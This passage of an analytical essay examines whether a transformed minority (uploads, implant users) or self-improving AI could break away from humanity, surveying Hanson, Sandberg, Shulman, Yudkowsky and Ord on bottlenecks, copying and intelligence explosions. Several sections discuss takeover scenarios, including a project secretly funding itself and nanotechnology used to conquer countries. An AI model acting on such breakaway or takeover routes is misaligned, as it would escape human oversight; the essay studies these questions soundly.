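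Computers show this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3 per cent.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) explains why a great improvement in one input usually adds little to the final product. Hanson argued that if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would barely change in the short term, because customers pay mostly for delivery. Whichever input improves most slowly eventually limits the whole process. He also thought that training would hold computers back, since nobody could cheaply produce more professionals who understood both computers and the work computers were meant to help with.

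The factor of two depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The formula above has a σ of one half, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats as low. Jones and Tonetti show that if work that earns a share x of income becomes infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

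With x = ½ and σ = ½, the factor is exactly 2. The estimates of σ they cite range from roughly 0.3, which gives a factor of about 1.35, to 0.7, which gives 5. At σ = 1 the factor has no limit. But those estimates measure substitution between machines and workers. Two groups of people can probably replace each other more easily than a machine can replace a person, since a transformed surgeon could presumably still drive a lorry.

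If the transformed can do both kinds of work, the ceiling on output disappears. Take a group with 100 units of work to offer. If all 100 must go into A, output is 1.98. If the group can move between jobs, it will put just under half its effort into B, the scarce kind, so that A, B and output are all 50.5. The bottleneck matters only if there is something the transformed can't do, or can't do any faster than other people. For example, they might be unable to make a crop ripen sooner or a ten-year drug trial finish early, and the law might require an ordinary human to sit on a jury.

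The arithmetic best supports the mass-uptake claim if some essential work must always be done by the people who do it now. Output then can't rise far until those people become more productive, and one way they could do so is by transforming themselves too. The claim therefore depends on which jobs people hold, since a society might need its nurses and electricians to transform, while it matters little whether its retired people do.

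A temporary bottleneck can also hold back growth for decades. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which people always perform some tasks with one in which machines eventually perform them all. If 5 per cent of tasks stay with people and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises 20-fold with a σ of 0.5 but less than 4-fold with a σ of 0.3, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. Yet when Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American private business, the two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

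Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts these results with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. For a transformed minority, the equivalent question is how quickly its members could learn to do everyone else's work or do without it.

### Investment, side effects and inventions

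In the model, transformation is free and instantaneous. In practice, about 2.6 billion people would have to go through the procedure in the busiest year of the 5-year spread, compared with about 340 million in the busiest year of the 40-year spread. Even the smaller number would require an immense system of clinics and trained staff, which somebody would have to pay for before the extra output arrived.

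Hanson's 1998 paper deals with this missing part. He assumes that people prefer to consume now and want a higher return on their savings if they expect to be richer later. With his standard values, the return they require is about 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Growth of 9 per cent a year would therefore need returns of about 12 per cent, and growth of 71 per cent would need about 74 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that his model gives for 1995. The worst project that investors fund has to earn that much, so a technology that makes only a few projects extremely profitable isn't enough. Companies would use up most of the extra profit racing to start those projects first. Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to produce very fast growth quickly. By extending past trends in saving, he estimated that all new technologies together might do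 so in about a century and a half.

He added the condition that investments must on balance benefit people who did not make them. An implant that helped its owner win lawsuits or outguess other traders would raise her income largely at other people's expense. Her k would look high if measured by her income, but total output would hardly change. The model counts every private gain as a gain for the world, so it may overstate growth.

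The arithmetic may also understate growth, because it assumes that untransformed people will always produce 1 unit a year, whatever the transformed discover. If inventions by a transformed 1 per cent doubled everyone else's output every two years, the whole economy would double every two years even if no one else were transformed. Early adopters might also already be unusually productive, since Tymes expected the most able people to join first. A high k would probably raise r, because people who saw their colleagues producing ten times as much would have more reason to follow them. Uploads could also copy themselves, which would increase the number of transformed minds without anyone else having to upload.

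## Whether a small transformed group could change the world alone

If a transformed minority could change the world by itself, it would not matter how slowly everyone else followed. Benford and More thought it could not, because its members would still need supplies and slower partners. Neither said how large a group would have to be to manage without the rest of humanity, a question Sandberg asked in his contribution to the 1998 symposium. In 1994, Hanson had described how a group might grow to almost any size without persuading anyone to join.

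### Do the leaders keep pulling away?

Sandberg worried that advantages compound. A technology that helps its few users also makes them more likely to get the next useful technology early. Rich countries can afford the scientists, engineers and businesspeople who speed up growth further, and many poor countries look almost static by comparison, even when they are doing reasonably well. Researchers in poor countries often can't afford the main journals in their fields, and those journals rarely accept their papers. Technology also accumulates, because people rarely lose useful knowledge for good. Builders forgot how to make pyramids and Roman concrete, but overall a Greek engineer could do what Egyptian engineers had done and more.

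Several forces work the other way. Someone who sells information still has it afterwards, so trading it can leave both sides better off, and an advanced group gains from having more capable customers. Scientists publish their results, which lets latecomers skip years of expensive research. Products also get cheaper. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 so many owned one that it was no longer a status symbol. Sandberg noted, however, that people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with one another.

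He thought the outcome depended on whether technologies spread faster than new ones appear. He therefore doubted that altering embryos' genes would create a hereditary upper class. For that to happen, the treatment would have to take much longer than a generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely.

A small model makes the comparison more exact. Let L be the capability of the leading group, which grows at a rate g. Let F be the capability of everyone else, who do no research of their own but close a fraction d of the gap each year:

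dL/dt = gL

dF/dt = d(L − F)

The ratio of L to F settles at 1 + g/d, and the followers end up ln(1 + g/d)/g years behind.

| Leaders' growth, g | Share of the gap closed each year, d | Leaders' advantage | Followers' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 1.3 times | 8.7 years |
| 69% (doubling yearly) | 50% | 2.4 times | 1.3 years |
| 69% | 10% | 7.9 times | 3.0 years |
| 69% | 1% | 70 times | 6.1 years |

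Sandberg asked whether the equalising forces were strong enough to keep differences finite. In this model they are, provided g and d stay constant. But a finite difference can still be very large. Followers only three years behind may have an eighth of the leaders' capability. The leaders' advantage grows without limit if g keeps rising, or if d falls towards zero because the leaders keep secrets or their discoveries become too hard for others to use. Sandberg thought amplifying intelligence would greatly speed up growth and might greatly speed up diffusion too, so he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow the differences between people.

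The model also poses a problem for the slow-transition claim. Once the ratio has settled, the followers reach each level of capability later than the leaders, but their capability grows exactly as fast, even if none of them has transformed.

### How large a group has to be

Sandberg's most original point is that specialisation keeps a small group from getting far ahead of everyone else in every area. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialise. New projects often combine several fields, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields. A development project therefore needs a minimum number of specialists, and a small group doesn't have the know-how to cover every area. If it hired the missing experts, it would no longer be small.

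Suppose there are 1,000 fields and each pair needs one person who understands both. That would take about 500,000 people, roughly the population of Malta. If each set of three fields needs its own specialist, it would take about 166 million. Many combinations would be useless and some people could cover several, so the true number might be far smaller, but it could hardly be a few dozen. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lay between a small nation and the entire world economy, but he offered no calculation to narrow that range.

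In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued against the idea of a "local singularity", in which one small group makes a sudden advance, uses it to make further advances and grows strong enough to take over everything. He thought this required two unusual conditions. Progress in the group's own field would have to depend only on that field, and that progress alone would have to be enough for a takeover. No technology so far has met both conditions. Chips, for example, keep getting harder to improve, and engineers have kept improving them because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

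The same essay discusses nanotechnology, which More had allowed as an exception to his argument. Nanotechnology might let a group build its own infrastructure, as Vinge expected. In Hanson's figures, manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of the economy, and its physical capital about 5 per cent. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only that capital. To cheapen nearly all of manufacturing, somebody would also have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, and fit the whole process into one machine. Hanson thought this would require much better artificial intelligence than anyone had.

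He also thought futurists underestimate these ties because human minds evolved in small tribes that made almost everything they needed, so people imagine that small groups in the future could do the same. This may be true, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong. Hanson conceded that self-sufficiency on this scale is physically possible, but he claimed that people would rarely choose it, since trade will usually make a group far more capable.

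On the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky gave an estimate close to Sandberg's. He expected a sudden takeover to need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more probably a large country. He thought a small laboratory might manage it only if computers could already do much of the design work when the breakthrough came. Hanson answered "Fair enough", but they still disagreed about how hard conquest would be. Yudkowsky thought even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries if it could get past their security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the problem.

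### Dominant technologies

Sandberg treated the possibility of a takeover separately, under the name "dominant technology", meaning one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing something similar or competing.
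- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Sandberg's test case was nuclear weapons. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it could not enforce worldwide control over their development. The nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from building bombs, but no single country gained power over all the rest. Sandberg expected the same of superintelligence and nanotechnology, because there would be earlier research, prototypes and rival groups.

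The case is good evidence against the idea that a large lead automatically turns into control. It is weaker evidence about groups whose lead grows by itself, since having bombs doesn't make a country think faster. The four conditions also describe a stronger outcome than the slow-transition claim has to rule out, since a minority could fail Sandberg's test completely and still change how everybody lives through the products it sells.

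### Copying instead of converting

So far, the group's size has meant the number of people who agree to join it. Hanson had already dropped that assumption in *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy, 1994). He imagined that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, well before they understand how the whole brain produces intelligence. They could then copy a person's brain into a computer, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works.

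Anyone who can run an upload can also copy it. A child takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer has the lawyer's skills as soon as somebody switches it on. After the first few people become uploads, the upload population can therefore grow without anyone else joining it. It can grow as fast as factories can build computers and bodies for the copies, if somebody pays.

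Suppose that 1,000 people upload and that copying doubles the number of uploads every month. There would be about a million uploads after ten months and 8.4 billion after 23, more than the original 8 billion people, although only one person in eight million chose to upload. This would be true even if Agar is right that most people would refuse, because the scenario requires only a thousand volunteers, and at least that many people would presumably come forward.

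Hardware is the obvious obstacle. Hanson assumed that a brain model running at ordinary speed needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, or about 125 terabytes. The 8.4 billion uploads would need about a trillion terabytes of memory, and factories would have to build half of that in the last month. If existing computers could run the first million uploads but the stock of suitable hardware then doubled only every two years, the remaining 13 doublings would take 26 years, which is the kind of timetable defenders of a slow transition expect.

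Better software could shorten this. Hanson later predicted that engineers would quickly find ways to run emulated brains with several orders of magnitude less computing, after which further gains would get hard (quoted in the researcher Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, 2008). A thousandfold saving would supply ten of the 13 doublings, and the other three would take six years. So with the same thousand volunteers, the transition could take two years, seven years or a quarter of a century, depending on computers and programming rather than on how many people want to be uploaded.

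Copying also weakens Sandberg's argument about specialists. A thousand people can't master half a million specialities, but if each were copied 500 times, every copy could learn one. Hanson described tiny uploads whose minds ran about 260 times as fast as ordinary ones, so ten years of study would take them about two weeks. Hanson recognised that this speed would help less at first, because people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and most of an upload's colleagues would be ordinary people. Half a million copies of a thousand minds might also lack the variety that creative work needs.

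### Wages and limits

Hanson expected wages to fall a long way. Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest she would accept. Many other contract lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her. One willing person, or a handful, is enough to do this to a whole profession. Where no upload has the right training, investors can lend a copy the money to learn the job.

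Sandberg cited the law of comparative advantage, by which an advanced group still gains from trading with a less advanced one. The law implies that ordinary people would have something to sell, but not that they would earn a comfortable living from it. If a company can run a copy for a dollar an hour, it won't pay an ordinary person much more than that for the same work. Hanson thought that jobs requiring a human body, such as cleaning, would hold out longer than jobs such as programming.

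The growth has to stop somewhere. It might stop at what Hanson called a values limit, where no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or continue to a subsistence limit, where copies can't pay for their own computers. He expected selection to push towards the subsistence limit, since uploads willing to work hard for low pay would soon outnumber the rest. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people to lend to.

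None of this requires ordinary people to become poor. Total wealth should rise, and someone who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads might get richer while earning no wages. This assumes that people own such shares, which many do not, and that the uploads repay their loans. Hanson worried that voters would demand a ban instead. A ban in one country would only move the work to another unless governments acted together. Hanson also argued that delay makes the change more abrupt, because computers keep getting cheaper and more uploads can run as soon as the first one works. That is nearly the opposite of Bess's advice to wait, although Bess wanted to give society time to adapt and Hanson was considering only the technology.

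His article does partly support the slow-transition claim. He wrote that the upload population could at first grow only as fast as people could arrange loans, build hardware and learn jobs, and the economy could absorb the new workers. Great speed would hardly be worth paying for while most colleagues and machinery worked at a human pace. Uploads would begin to set their own pace once there were enough of them to work mainly with one another.

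In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggests that emulated minds, which he calls "ems", could displace people in most jobs within perhaps a century, after which the economy might double every few weeks. Even a doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he explains that the slow growth of the human population holds the economy back, whereas the number of ems can grow as fast as factories can build them. According to Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), a summary of one of his talks, the transition would last less than a decade and most ems would be copies of the most productive humans.

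In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument but still found the book's reasoning not very rigorous. The wage forecast follows from ordinary supply and demand if ems are cheap and someone is willing to be copied. The growth forecast is much more speculative, because an economy that doubles every few weeks also has to double its power stations, mines and chip factories.

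### A project that copies its own engineers

Shulman thought that a single project could break away before any of this spread to the wider economy. Once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled worker's wages, the project that built it has no reason to hire outsiders or cooperate with rivals. It can copy its own engineers, who already know the design. Computing hardware then limits further progress, and the supply of experts no longer does. He described the process with three quantities: the research done so far, s, in researcher-years; the hardware available, h; and the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, e, which rises as research accumulates. In symbols,

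ds/dt = h · e(s)

Suppose 5,000 engineers build the first emulation and their government then gives the project enough computers to run 50 million copies. By the equation, research would run 10,000 times as fast, so a decade's work at the old pace would take under nine hours. That figure is not credible, because the equation treats ten thousand researchers working for an hour as equal to one researcher working for ten thousand hours, and it has no term for experiments that take a fixed time.

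Shulman also wrote that raising h tenfold over the level needed for steady growth would cause an "immediate explosion". Under the equation, though, it would only produce the same sequence of improvements ten times as fast. If improvements are running out, the project reaches the end of them ten times sooner. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Sandberg concluded in his later overview that even small increasing returns produce radical growth in most current models, so Shulman's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on the returns as well as the computers.

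A small group would need someone to supply its hardware. In Shulman's main scenario, a national government gives the project much of the country's computing capacity. He thought that a government would seize the technology from any private firm caught using it. Failing government support, the project could sell books, music and games online anonymously, or negotiate secretly with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. Hanson had argued that the market would not accept emulated workers overnight, since regulators, customers and employers might each take months or years to adjust. Selling novels avoids most of that delay, because readers don't have to deal with the author.

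All these plans rely on untransformed people, but very few. The project needs a government, some paying customers or several dozen rich backers, so half of humanity does not have to reorganise itself first. If a large state backed it, the project would also be about the size that Sandberg and Yudkowsky thought necessary.

Copies might also cooperate unusually well. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggests that a project could test an emulation exhaustively, by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software, and then copy only a mind whose loyalties it knew. The copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted apart. They could then work together without laws or contracts to enforce cooperation. The frictions More describes come largely from organisations whose members want different things, so a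 group of copies would have fewer of them internally, though it would still face the usual ones when dealing with outsiders.

### Implant designers who use their own implants

People who keep their biological brains are in a much weaker position. Suppose everyone at an implant company receives an implant that makes them better at designing implants. They design an improved model, have it fitted, and then design a better one. This is Good's feedback loop with people in place of machines, and it starts with a few hundred people at most. A group whose gain grows fast enough can speed up the whole economy while the group is still tiny, so whether this happens depends on how long each round of the loop takes.

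The figures below are invented, but the steps are ones that any such company would have to take.

| Step | Months with ordinary thinking | Months if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the implant | 24 | 0 |
| Making it | 6 | 6 |
| Testing it in animals | 12 | 12 |
| Testing it in people | 36 | 36 |
| Surgery, healing and practice | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 84 | 60 |

Even infinitely fast designers would complete the loop only 1.4 times as quickly. If every new model doubled their productivity, it would double every five years, or rise by about 15 per cent a year. That is below Davidson's 30 per cent threshold, even if the designers produced everything in the world. The company could start work on the next model during the trials, but its designers would not yet benefit from the implant they were testing.

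The loop depends on outsiders at almost every step. Other firms supply the chips, the electrodes and the surgical equipment. Surgeons have to operate, investors have to wait years for a return, and patients have to buy the product. The company also needs outsiders for its trials. If a complication strikes one person in 1,000 and the company fits the implant only to its own 500 employees, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them will have it, and the company will wrongly think the implant is safe. It would have to test about 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Even very clever researchers would need ten years to find harm that takes that long to appear.

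Designers willing to take the risk could skip the human trials. With instant design, the loop would then take two years, and doubling every two years is growth of about 41 per cent a year, which passes Davidson's threshold if the designers produce most of the world's output. Biology and other people's rules both limit this group, though a government frightened of a rival might waive the rules.

Software updates offer a safer shortcut. If the company can improve an implant by changing its program, the designers need only one operation and can then update as often as they like, within the limits of the electrodes already in place. It is hard to say how quickly a brain would adjust to an update. *The Man Who Controls Computers With His Mind*, a newspaper feature, describes a volunteer named DeGray who hit dozens of targets in a row within minutes of starting his first trial, and who has since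 spent more than 1,800 hours in nearly 400 sessions controlling various devices. People can evidently learn to move a cursor quickly, but nobody has yet had to learn to use an implant that adds to reasoning or memory, so we can't tell from DeGray's experience how long that would take.

The loop can't start until an implant improves a healthy person's thinking. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, told a conference in Seoul that an otherwise healthy person might receive one of the company's implants in about three to four years, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. He described the benefit as talking to an AI model at the speed of thought. This faster connection would save a designer some typing, but any improvement in the designs might come from the model rather than the designer's own thinking.

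Uploads would avoid most of the waiting, because modifying an upload's mind means editing software and requires no surgery or healing. Researchers could make a backup, try a change on a thousand copies and restore the original if it went wrong. If the copies ran at 260 times ordinary speed, researchers could observe a year of side effects in a day and a half. Hanson foresaw such experiments on uploads' values, repeated from identical starting points, but said he did not advocate them.

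Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, finds that computing is still far from its physical speed limits, so minds in computers might become much faster than Hanson's. Some delays would remain. Because signals can't go faster than light, a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than a minute to someone thinking a thousand times as fast as normal. Concrete would also take as long to set as it does now.

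### When a minority breaks away

A small transformed group cannot advance faster than everyone else if it needs more kinds of expertise than its members can learn, if each improvement has to be made in a living body, if it must buy its equipment from factories that expand slowly, or if a government can stop it and wants to. People with implants would face all four constraints for a long time. Children born from edited embryos would face them too, and would also need time to grow up.

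To break away, a group has to escape all of these limits. It must be able to copy its experts or train new ones very quickly, and to improve itself mainly by changing software. It needs enough computers and electricity to keep growing, either from its own factories or from a state or rich backers. It also needs permission, or a way to manage without it. Uploads would, almost by their nature, meet the conditions for expertise and software. Whether they had enough hardware would depend on how much computing capacity already existed when the first upload began running. Hanson's argument about delay implies that more would be available if uploads arrived later.

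A small transformed group would not need to keep its discoveries secret to change the world. Sharing them would give up some of its lead, but it would also speed up everyone else, including the factories the group depends on. A few thousand uploads who sold good designs to every chipmaker in the world would depend entirely on untransformed people, who would have good reason to work quickly.

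## Machines that improve themselves without public uptake

Uploading and implants depend on people who agree to change themselves, but an AI company can keep improving its model while everyone else lives as before, provided it has staff, chips, electricity and money. If the superhuman minds are machines, anyone who expects a slow transition needs a reason other than slow public adoption.

### Where the argument assumes transformed people

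The second and third premises, about how many people would transform themselves and how soon, may be right about implants and uploading, but they have no bearing on how many machines there will be or how quickly those machines will improve. The premise that a singularity must change civilisation as a whole still matters, and so does the premise that the minority could not transform the world alone, if "the minority" now means some machines and the people who run them.

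Mass adoption is easy to assume without noticing, as More did in his 1998 comment. He thought that even a greatly advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference beside billions of augmented people, linked by better software to one another and to their companies. That comparison assumes that people have already augmented themselves on a mass scale. If nobody has, the machine's lead is over ordinary people and is much larger. His remarks about money and cooperation don't depend on this assumption, and they apply to a machine as much as to a person.

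Benford imagined a few people leaving the rest behind and then having to bargain with them for supplies. A machine in a company's data centre is still tied to the wider economy through its owners. They already have electricity contracts, paying customers and lawyers, so much of the bargaining is done before the machine becomes clever. But these ties also give outsiders leverage, since a government can probably cut off a data centre more easily than it can control a scattered group of enhanced people.

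### A seed that needs no converts

Yudkowsky's comment for the same symposium almost entirely leaves out the public's choices. He divided the singularity into two stages. In the "Horizon", the first people or specialists with more than human ability speed up progress and disrupt society, perhaps for a generation. Then somebody writes a "seed" AI, a program that can improve its own code, which he thought would usually take less than a year. The seed could start far below the human level because each improvement would help it find the next. He thought the whole series of improvements could take a fraction of a second.

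A few transformed people might help write the seed, but nobody else would have to join them. Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us". By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species in the cosmos rather than every person. He was equally firm that most members of most species go through the singularity without ever accepting it.

He explained in his comment how the machine would grow but said very little about how a very clever program would gain physical power, which is the step that Benford and More disputed. He wrote that superior force would override whatever evolution had dictated, and he did not know whether the result would upgrade people or take them apart for their atoms. He also had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target rather than a prediction. That year passed without a singularity, though his guess was some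 time between 2005 and 2030.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also contributed to the symposium, doubted that superhuman machines would take over everything people care about. He distinguished a "Dominant AI", which would do that, from a "Limited AI", which might excel in some niche that people hardly occupy. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. Very intelligent beings may also lack the desire or ability to rule. Nielsen's example was the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. If Nielsen is right, a machine could improve itself enormously while large parts of human life stayed much the same.

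### How short a cycle has to become

Yudkowsky's fraction of a second depends on how quickly a machine can complete one round of improvement and begin the next. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, focused on this speed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* in August 2026. Real improvements come in steps, although most equations for a runaway treat them as continuous. A company uses one model to help design its successor, which cannot help until it is built. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

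The mathematics of self-improvement differs greatly depending on whether a system improves in steps or continuously. If a system's ability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current ability, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each cycle takes a year, ability grows this much in five years but remains finite after any number of years. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dx/dt = x², ability reaches infinity after one year.

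Ord uses "singular growth" for growth that reaches infinity by a definite date. Let T₁ be the length of the first cycle, T₂ the length of the second, and so on. He proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited time.
- Ability eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue.

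Growth is singular only if both conditions hold. If the cycles last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit. A million of them take about 14 years, and growth is never singular, however much each cycle adds. If they last 1 year, ¼ of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and growth is singular even if each cycle adds only the same small amount.

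In a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. To show the effect of a minimum cycle time, the table compares this case with one in which no cycle can take less than three months and one in which every cycle takes two years. The entries are multiples of the starting speed.

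| Years elapsed | Every cycle takes 2 years | Cycles halve, but never below 3 months | Cycles halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | Infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | No value |
| 10 | 32 | 537 million | No value |

The three-month minimum prevents singular growth, but computing speed still rises sixteenfold every year. Ord thinks a minimum of some kind is very likely. He describes a plausible course in which growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as machines shorten the cycle. Growth then settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and levels off as the machines approach some limit on their ability.

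Ord's result counts against a literally vertical curve of progress, but it does little to support the claim that the transition would be slow. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

### What happens inside the laboratory

Whether outsiders can delay the cycle depends on what the machine is improving. Ord gives examples of cycles that take seconds, months and decades. The last column of this table follows from what each kind of work involves.

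| What the machine improves | Time per cycle | Outsiders who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work | Seconds | None |
| Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data | Months | Suppliers of chips and electricity |
| The equipment that makes chips, such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography | Decades | Equipment makers, chip factories and their own suppliers |

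The fastest loop runs entirely inside the laboratory, but Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly, because redesigning the scaffold (the software around the model) leaves the model itself unchanged. The slowest loop involves much of an international industry. A company would probably need several loops at once to make large and lasting gains, and the slow ones would matter more as the fast ones approached their limits.

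The public doesn't appear in the table, but somebody has to pay for the chips. If customers pay, the loop depends indirectly on how many people use the product, but investors can pay long before customers arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, treats the spending of the big technology companies as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, largely because of what they expected AI to be able to do later. The review adds that some of this spending may reflect fear of falling behind a rival, which would make it a less reliable forecast.

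Uptake might also matter because it provides information. Ord notes that existing training data lacks much of what people know but seldom write down, including the context in which they work. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. A laboratory can create millions of those tasks, but it can't learn on its own how a hospital ward runs. To get much better at work that depends on such knowledge, a model might first have to go into use. However, this would presumably take only a few hundred cooperative hospitals, not mass uptake.

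### Whether the loop sustains itself

A loop can run inside a laboratory and still fade out. Ord describes a standard way to model this, which begins with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of ideas. Let A be the efficiency of an AI system, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed, then

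dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when there are more researchers. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15 per cent, so progress accelerates. If β is 0.9, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 19 per cent, and progress slows unless somebody adds more computers. The machines are the same in both cases, and public opinion about implants affects neither outcome.

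A few years of data on these exponents would not completely settle the matter because, as Ord points out, whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future course of the loop. If some measure of ability rose by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it could continue like that for ever without becoming infinite. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

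The equation also describes something narrower than Good's intelligence explosion. Greater efficiency means more or faster copies of the same kind of worker, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". A system with unlimited computing power might still perform poorly at tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect a slow transition regardless of how people feel about self-transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from applying it in a useful product, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt that product. A laboratory may be able to invent methods very quickly, but it can't adopt products on everyone else's behalf.

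They expect adoption to set the pace because so much has to change outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues, who call people with this view "economic skeptics", list the main obstacles. Some work needs factories and robots that nobody has built yet, and some needs a regulator's permission. Firms have to reorganise, and their productivity may fall at first while they pay for the changes. Workers and voters may resist. More made much the same case in 1998. Both arguments concern the uptake of products rather than self-transformation.

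The reply is a strong argument against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would change the world in a week. It less clearly rules out a rapid transition later, because delaying a change does not necessarily limit how fast it happens once it begins. In the earlier model of leaders and followers, the followers stay behind, but their capability eventually grows as fast as the leaders'.

Adoption can keep the transition slow permanently only if it limits how much change people can absorb in a year. There is some reason to think it does, since a hospital that can rebuild its procedures only once every five years won't benefit from each new model as it appears. It can still skip four generations and adopt the fifth, making rare but very large changes. A firm run mostly by machines might not need five years to reorganise, and such firms could outcompete and replace slow organisations without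 persuading them to change.

Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They say forecasts of AGI depend on whether existing methods can produce such systems, how quickly ability would rise once AI speeds up AI research, and how fast the systems would spread. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people widely use it and when it measurably affects things like jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

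The reviewers don't assume that the gaps between these dates will be as long as they were for electricity, where productivity gains lagged adoption by two to four decades. A company can distribute software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The reviewers also suggest that sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. This is speculative, but it is a good objection to assuming that organisations will always reorganise slowly, since only people planned the past reorganisations.

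Sarma and colleagues cite a survey that seems to give the skeptics strong support. In 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. However, they also present the 69-year gap as an example of how much a question's wording affects the answers, so it is poor evidence for a delay of that length. Their review should be read with some caution because language models wrote most of the first drafts. The human researchers report finding and correcting invented references and factual mistakes.

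### Explosive growth without converts

In an earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that can do people's work would push growth past Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent a year. Their main argument, which is close to Hanson's about ems, is that if AI could substitute for workers, investors could increase the workforce by buying computers, and the higher output would pay for still more computers.

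They estimated what this might cost. If a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, running an equally powerful program would have cost about $15,000 a year at the time. In their model, growth would then exceed 30 per cent a year if people saved at least a fifth of output, as Western countries have often done. If the brain does ten times as many operations, the program would cost $150,000 a year and people would have to save everything they produced, which is impossible. But the price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years, which would eliminate a tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

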